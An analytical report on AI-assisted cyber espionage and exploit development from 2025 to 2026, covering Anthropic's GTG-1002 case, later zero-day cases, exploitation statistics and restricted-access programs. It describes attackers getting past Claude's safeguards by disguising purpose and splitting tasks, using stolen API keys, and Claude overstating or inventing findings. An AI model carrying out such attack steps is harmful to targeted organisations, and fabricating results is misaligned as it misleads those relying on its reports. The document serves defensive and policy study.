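Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that attackers the company calls GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. Some coverage confused targets with victims. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations.

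Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the dangers of advanced models, explained why at a congressional hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He cited technical evidence from the network the group used to hide itself, and targets that matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept to the Chinese workday, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

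The working hours are weak evidence because they fit anyone in the same time zone and are easy to fake. The technical evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic kept it private. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would more naturally have used a private model than an American one whose developer was likely to notice them. She suspected they wanted to be seen. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. Saade's observation is a reason for some caution about the attribution, but it does not point to another culprit.

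### Claude's work and the operators' decisions

The operators built a harness that connected Claude to mostly open-source security tools. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that building the harness was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and have Claude survey its systems, look for flaws and report back.

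Exploit code played a limited part. In one example from Anthropic, Claude found a flaw of a well-known type in a target's systems, wrote an exploit for it and checked that it worked. After a person approved, Claude used the exploit to get in. It then relied on stolen login details and spent much of its time searching databases and sorting the results by intelligence value.

This was much easier than the browser and kernel exploits that models wrote in 2026, although the target was a real organisation. Anthropic noted that the group depended little on advanced exploit development, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic did not report how many of the confirmed intrusions began with an exploit that Claude had written.

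People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details and which data to take. In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimated that each operation needed perhaps four to six critical decisions from a person. Graham listed this dependence on people as a limitation of the attack. But the operators may have wanted to keep control, since an agent that attacked the wrong system could have exposed them. Anthropic's account does not show whether Claude could have continued without approval.

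Claude also made mistakes, which slowed the operators down because they had to check its results. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not report how often they happened.

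### The 80 to 90% estimate

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It based this on the pace of activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them. But it described the figure variously as a share of "tactical work", of the campaign and of the campaign's tasks, and did not publish the calculation.

The operator's share depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic gave approximate times for two parts of the operation, and one can calculate the operator's share of the time by comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.

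| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3% to 4% |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4% to 5% |

Claude did at least 95% of the work on these two tasks, measured by time, but made none of the critical decisions. Its share of the work on the whole project would be lower if that included the weeks or months people may have spent building the harness.

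The estimate may also miss human work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude, not what the operators did with other tools or models. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. That figure is easier to interpret but has the same weakness.

Anthropic's post also misstated Claude's speed, originally claiming that it had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing instructions one at a time, so it is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence that Claude made good decisions by itself, because a simple script can also send requests quickly.

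### Judging intent from a single request

The operators misrepresented the purpose of their requests and hid how the requests were connected. Claude's refusal training did not stop them, partly because each task looked legitimate on its own. Authorised security testers make many of the same requests.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. Such a flag would have caught some of the group's activity, but also a lot of ordinary security work. Flagging requests for review would do less harm than blocking them, but someone would still have to distinguish attackers from legitimate users.

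A simplified calculation shows why a longer record helps identify attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 users doing security work is an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as honest testers. If the requests are independent, each one doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, so after *n* requests the odds are 2^*n* to 999.

| Suspicious requests seen | Chance that the user is an attacker |
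|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% |

Blocking users after one request would stop about 500 honest testers for every attacker. Waiting for 15 requests would make most blocks correct, but by then the attacker would have received up to 15 useful answers. Real cases are harder because an authorised test can involve the same sequence of requests as a crime.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign within two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

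In Anthropic's two examples, Claude took a combined three to ten hours to exploit a flaw and extract a database, so even an alarm on the second day could have come too late for the first victim. Finding the pattern probably limited the number of intrusions but could not prevent all of them.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Anthropic has since begun blocking prohibited requests in real time on its most capable models. This works best for openly harmful requests, and Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program. The GTG-1002 campaign is therefore evidence only about the safeguards in place in September 2025.

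### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not check Anthropic's account or find out whether the same group had attacked their own systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that it contained no "actionable intelligence".

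Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations it had agreements with. Graham repeated this under oath and added that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This could help the recipients protect themselves, but neither man named one that could publicly confirm the story.

Beaumont also objected that the group used only standard techniques, which defenders could already detect. Anthropic largely agreed about the techniques, but considered the automation new. Lawfare found the use of open-source tools "exactly what we'd expect", since an attacker who already has working tools has little reason to build new ones. Standard techniques can still do more damage if one person can use them against many targets at once.

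Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks the AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened, and how reliable Claude's output had been. Anthropic's report does not answer these questions in enough detail for an outsider to recalculate the 80 to 90% estimate.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. This misreads the figure. It is an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how often it obeyed or succeeded, and most of the attempted intrusions failed.

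Other sceptics doubted that agents could complete multi-step attacks without human help. That doubt was reasonable in 2025, though there was already some evidence against it. At the same hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. AISI's tests in 2026 showed that newer models could complete such attacks. These results make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they cannot show what Claude did in September 2025.

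Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta competed with Anthropic. Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies it favoured, including government testing of models and limits on AI chip exports to China, and it used the report to promote Claude for cyber defence. But the report was partly embarrassing for Anthropic, because it described a failure of the company's safeguards and a model that invented results.

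### MITRE's entry and later evidence

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. The catalogue lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. The entry's technique notes cite Anthropic's November report. MITRE translated Anthropic's claims into standard categories, including the claim that Claude developed an exploit and used it to enter a target's systems. The entry does not show that MITRE examined a victim's computers or Anthropic's records, so it is not independent confirmation. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about the attackers, describing them as having a "likely China nexus".

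Graham testified under oath at the congressional hearing, which gave him a stronger reason to be accurate, but he was still speaking for Anthropic. The lawmakers started from the company's account and sometimes went beyond it. For instance, Magaziner described an attack on US organisations, whereas Graham's written statement referred to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but Graham did not say so.

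In June 2026, Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other malicious users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. But it received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale because of how it used an agent to link the stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues also report that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Their analysis also comes from Anthropic, and Klein is one of its three authors.

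Anthropic was more open in a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which includes indicators of compromise for newer campaigns. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report, although it gave no overall figures for misuse. The report answers the critics' complaint for later cases but does not supply the missing evidence for GTG-1002.

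SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that outside researchers have also found attackers' own records of using Claude Code in a separate Chinese campaign. Claims about AI autonomy need checking case by case, because in another campaign the security research group Unit 42 found that an AI agent had launched attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from manual exploitation.

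Anthropic's account is fairly good evidence that attackers misused Claude, because a company has little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards. Beaumont and Easterly questioned the report's value and the AI's contribution, but not whether the misuse had happened. Claude therefore probably wrote a working exploit for a real attacker despite the safeguards in place at the time, though one case cannot show how often those safeguards failed.

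The attribution, the number of victims and the 80 to 90% estimate depend much more on trusting Anthropic's analysis. A victim with its own records could confirm an intrusion and identify the exploit used. To establish how much Claude did without help, an investigator would need access to the group's conversations with the model, and probably also to the work the group's operators did elsewhere.

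## Exploits that attackers built with AI in 2026

The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 made little use of advanced exploits. In 2026, Google and Anthropic both reported attackers who had used AI to write exploits for flaws that were not yet public.

### The zero-day that Google found

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use against many victims at once. Google believes they developed it with AI, and said this was the first such case it had identified.

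The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. The attacker still needed a valid login, so the exploit was much less powerful than the browser exploits that models wrote in laboratory tests the same spring.

The developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program. Such a mistake does not cause a crash, so automatic tools that look for crashes tend to miss it. Google argues that language models are good at finding these mistakes because they can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code does. It adds that models still struggle with the complicated access rules in large business systems.

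Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The criminals' script contained many explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Criminals have little reason to explain the code in a private tool, so this is good evidence that a model wrote the script. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google said that models are good at finding this kind of mistake, which fits its account, but human researchers find such mistakes too.

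The criminals may never have used the exploit. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and said that its own discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the maker has issued a patch and that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. The article calls this the "first confirmed case of its kind", which is stronger than Google's wording.

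Google did not name the model the criminals used, but does not think it was Google's own model, Gemini. They could have used another company's service with safeguards or an open-weight model with almost none. The case therefore cannot show whether the criminals had to overcome any safeguards, or which ones failed.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that for every zero-day traceable to AI "there are probably many more out there". This is plausible because Google's evidence came from comments that a more careful criminal would have deleted, but Google did not estimate how many more there are. Such clues will also become less useful as more programmers use AI for routine coding, because an AI-written script will then be little evidence that AI also found the flaw.

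Google's report also describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and check proofs of concept. Google thinks this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could have managed without AI. Since many organisations take weeks to install patches, such a stock could do more damage than a single zero-day that requires a password.

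### GTG-10007 and its possible zero-days

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more useful for judging safeguards, because the attackers used Claude, which Anthropic monitors and protects against misuse. It covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they do not represent ordinary misuse.

Two of them involved exploits for flaws that were not public:

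| | GTG-10007 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | One French-speaking hacktivist |
| Organisations targeted | About 50 | 42 |
| New flaws | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month | One undocumented flaw |
| Known use of the new flaws | Attempts against government organisations | At least four websites |

GTG-10007 probably worked from Changsha, in China's Hunan province. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two undergraduates running an automated "exploit foundry". Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of them had already interned at a security company. The case is therefore weak evidence that students without experience or colleagues could do the same.

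The group used Claude to study a major security product and found several unknown vulnerabilities, which it confirmed in its own laboratory. It also produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices. It found more than a dozen possible zero-days in its research on network devices.

GTG-10007's findings may not all be real vulnerabilities, and Anthropic does not report that any manufacturer has confirmed them. When Anthropic's own scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, the project's maintainers accepted only five. At that rate, a dozen reports would contain one or two real vulnerabilities, though GTG-10007 may have done better because it tested its exploits on copies of the products.

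It is also unclear how much damage the new exploits did. The group took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic writes that some intrusions came from the group's automated exploitation and others from weak or stolen passwords. It does not say which method worked against which victim, or whether the attempts against government devices succeeded.

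### GTG-50029 and a flaw in WordPress

In the spring of 2026, GTG-50029, a hacktivist working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Claude helped write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress. The exploit gave the hacktivist administrator access without a valid login and worked on at least four victims' websites.

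This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can write a working exploit despite safety measures. The flaw was not public, and the victims were real. Anthropic was hosting the model, so Claude was operating under its ordinary safeguards unless the access keys the hacktivist had stolen came with special permissions.

Anthropic is still the only source for the central facts. It does not say whether Claude discovered the flaw or only wrote the exploit, and it does not name the websites. Confirmation from WordPress's developers or one of the victims would make the evidence much stronger.

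The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members. The 14 organisations and the four websites are both minimum counts, but they suggest that most of the intrusions began in some other way. For instance, the hacktivist used a different weakness to take about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

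### Exploits as one part of an attack

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic notes that the stronger models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work, and these may well have helped. Another possible explanation is that attackers had little time and few ways to misuse the Mythos models, since Mythos Preview reached selected partners only in April and Mythos 5 followed in June.

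The attackers therefore got their exploits from models that had performed much worse in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8, for example, completed no exploits for the Windows kernel. Those results poorly predict what a model can do against easier targets, such as websites and neglected network devices.

Anthropic considers mass production of exploits a danger, but thinks the use of AI throughout an attack is a greater one. It reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. The WordPress case is consistent with this, because a familiar type of mistake can produce a new flaw, and the hacktivist had other ways to gain access.

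Intrusions by criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, illustrate Anthropic's point. Most began with stolen login details. In one case, the criminals used a single stolen token, which works like a password, to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

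Safeguards that block only requests for exploits would do little to prevent such thefts, because much of the work is searching databases and writing ordinary scripts, which legitimate administrators also do. People still chose the targets, and Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. Giving models more autonomy let attackers work faster and target more victims, but did not by itself make an intrusion more harmful.

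### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

A larger set of cases also suggests that exploits are only part of the problem. Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify.

| Use of Claude | Accounts | Share of 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 560 | 67% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 54 | 6.5% |

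Malware is harmful software, such as a program that steals passwords. An attacker can deliver it with an exploit or by tricking someone into installing it. The study's main figures do not count exploits separately, so they do not measure how often Claude wrote one. According to those figures, far more of these attackers used Claude to prepare their tools than to move through a network they had already entered.

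Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The percentages also cover only selected accounts, so they do not show that the total number of attackers grew.

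Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest. This supports Anthropic's view that an attacker no longer needs great skill to get dangerous help from a model. But the scores measure how concerning a case was, not whether the attack succeeded.

All of these accounts predate the release of Mythos Preview and describe how attackers used the public models of 2025 and early 2026. Attackers could probably do more with the models available by the end of 2026.

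### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Exploits that researchers build with AI can also precede real attacks. In 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working exploits for flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that PHP's maintainers already knew of the problem.

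At least part of AI's contribution was therefore to show that an old bug was dangerous. This fits Epoch AI's finding that models had improved more clearly at writing exploits than at finding flaws. It also means developers may need to reconsider other bugs they once judged harmless.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing patches on 21 October for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. Many people expected mass attacks on websites. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by the next day. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had succeeded.

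Some attackers may have tried to exploit the flaws before disclosure. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempt on about 17 October. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently.

Around 26 October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that attackers had exploited decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attacks, but that he had seen no evidence of a real breach. Publicly available exploits did not seem to work, and Calif had not released its own. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported similar findings.

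That changed within days, when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into a network, and hit targets in four countries. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) linked the attackers to China and reported that two of the compromised systems belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers had combined the PHP exploit with another to gain full control.

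The widespread attacks on websites had still not appeared by 30 October, when a follow-up, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported no confirmed victims among WordPress sites. More than 22.6 million internet-exposed systems were potentially vulnerable. Twenty-four firewalls are few by comparison, but each may protect an entire organisation.

The number of attempts was a poor guide to the danger. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts against the security company's decoys and confirmed two successes, both from the same internet address. The low success rate shows that most attackers did not have a working exploit, so it doesn't measure how often a working one succeeds. Attackers who choose their victims carefully may also never touch a decoy.

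Whittaker credits the early, confidential distribution of patches with preventing much of the expected damage, but also thinks the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. On 23 November, Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* that a related flaw had reopened a similar route for attackers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been justified.

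None of these reports shows that the attackers used AI. They may have worked from the patches, written their exploits by hand or got them from someone else. The PHP case is good evidence that AI can help researchers turn a neglected bug into a serious exploit, but it does not confirm that attackers have done the same.

### More recorded flaws and a smaller exploited share

Most flaws never attract an attack like the one on PHP. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3% (95% confidence interval, 0.7% to 2.2%). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and exploits.

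For software in general, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) divides the number of flaws first exploited in a period by the number recorded in that period. This ratio was 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The 1.4% is close to the 1.3% for flaws found by AI, so there is no sign that attackers favour those flaws. But VulnCheck's ratio includes older flaws that attackers have only just begun to exploit, whereas the 1.3% covers a fixed group of flaws, most of which attackers have had little time to exploit.

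In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months. The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws fell because the number of recorded flaws grew faster, by 45%.

If attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* reports 48,196 flaws recorded in 2025. At a share of 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 675 of them, or about 1,350 if the total doubled.

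The real share was higher in 2025, when VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, or about 1.8% of the flaws recorded that year. The table compares 2025 with the first half of 2026. The number of recorded flaws for that half-year is an estimate from VulnCheck's figures (495 divided by 1.4%), and the last column doubles the half-year numbers.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | All of 2026, if the pace continued |
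|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws | 48,196 | About 35,000 | About 71,000 |
| Newly exploited flaws | 884 | 495 | 990 |
| Exploited share | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

At that pace, attackers would start exploiting about 12% more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, while the number of recorded flaws would grow by almost half.

The number of exploited flaws matters more to defenders than the share of flaws that are exploited. A company still has to repair every exploited flaw in its own software, and now has to find those flaws in a much longer list.

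### Why the totals do not isolate AI's effect

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises an analysis by FIRST, an association of security response teams, which attributes the rise in recorded flaws both to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in reporting, though the count doesn't show how much each contributed. In mid-2026, the count was running more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast and was on track to reach roughly 66,000.

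Changes in reporting also affect the list of exploited flaws. Garrity links much of the list's growth since 2024 to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to far more flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have been exploiting many of these flaws before the flaws had CVE numbers.

VulnCheck's list also does not show whether AI helped to write an exploit. AI helped to discover the 14 exploited flaws in Garrity's sample, but attackers may have written the exploits without it. They may also have used AI to exploit some of the flaws that people had found by hand. Counting public exploit code would not solve this problem, because VulnCheck found that much of the AI-generated exploit code published in 2025 did not work or was fake.

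If AI speeds up exploit writing, the first sign should be that attackers exploit flaws sooner after publication, but the evidence for this is mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. However, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, nearly the same as VulnCheck's comparison figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

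By June, attackers had not repeated on a large scale what Mythos Preview did with Windows patches in the laboratory. Garrity concludes that AI's effect had been "real but modest" and that companies had exaggerated it. His data end before the release of Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, so his conclusion may not hold for the rest of the year.

The number of exploited flaws could stay level even if models help attackers write more exploits, because models may also help companies remove flaws sooner. Evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the count of exploited flaws from 2026 will keep growing after the year ends.

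## Restricted access and proposed laws

Developers responded to this evidence sooner than lawmakers did. From April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their models' strongest cyber abilities only to selected defenders. The US government mostly relied on the companies' cooperation, but in June it used export controls to restrict a model already on sale.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the first organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview. They were eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public, because it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

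On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, the low end of that range, Anthropic's 200 or so partners would make up 0.1% of it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

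### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In the same post, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, so the new safeguards were presumably almost ready when it wrote the post.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable blocks high-risk work, including security tests of industrial control systems, even for users who have permission. Anthropic expects to keep this block until it has better ways to ensure that only legitimate users have access.

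When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions, including those about biology and chemistry. Opus 4.8 may still answer the request, but it is less capable and has its own safeguards.

### Anthropic's three access tiers

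The Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic describes them as follows:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
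| Red Team Access | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence that they do this work legitimately, such as professional certifications or past test reports. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, and Anthropic is moving the Glasswing members into that tier.

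Applicants for the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks and use phishing-resistant logins. This gives weaker assurance than an inspection would. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and reorganised it in August under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's refusal training in place. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work, which refuse fewer requests.

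OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most dangerous requests. It mainly helps with routine defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The test measured only whether a model would respond and didn't check whether its exploits worked.

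Access to GPT-6 Astra is narrower than OpenAI first planned. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a few testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities first and Daybreak Blue customers would follow. According to OpenAI, Astra still had its standard safeguards for Blue customers in November, and it refused fewer requests only for Red customers. Red is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key.

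### What the head start achieved

By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic described as high-severity or critical. But defenders had exclusive access to such a model only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after calling existing safeguards inadequate.

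The public version had strong safeguards, so the more important date is when a similar model became available without them. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached roughly the level of Mythos 5 about five months later.

None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic writes that the only case in the report involving either model was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. This record of misuse is encouraging so far, although attackers had had little time to try the models before the report.

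### Leaks, stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, even though access was restricted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had used it regularly since. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

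Vetting also cannot stop someone who steals an approved customer's access. Programs connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. A thief with the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the developer's records list the activity as the customer's. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

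Anthropic describes a market in which thieves sell such keys to brokers, who supply unauthorised resellers of AI access. One reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, tried to gain access to restricted models. The attacker broke into an AI supplier's testing system and took keys for several developers' models, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

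This is good evidence that Anthropic's controls on that model withstood one determined criminal. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, because many outside organisations have access to it and any of them could lose a key. Anthropic requires members of its programme to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. A stolen key would then be useful for much less than three weeks. But the hacktivist's software switched between several stolen keys, so shorter key lifetimes would hinder such an attacker but might not stop the attacks.

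### Defenders left out

Forrester, a technology advisory firm, argues that requiring approval and "a hefty wallet" widens the gap between rich and poor defenders. The admission rules favour established organisations. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development.

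Small companies often hire outsiders to test their systems, so they also depend on how the programmes treat security firms. Anthropic lets approved firms use its models for clients, but only after a separate review of each service. OpenAI limits Daybreak to a customer's internal work and refers other firms to a partner programme.

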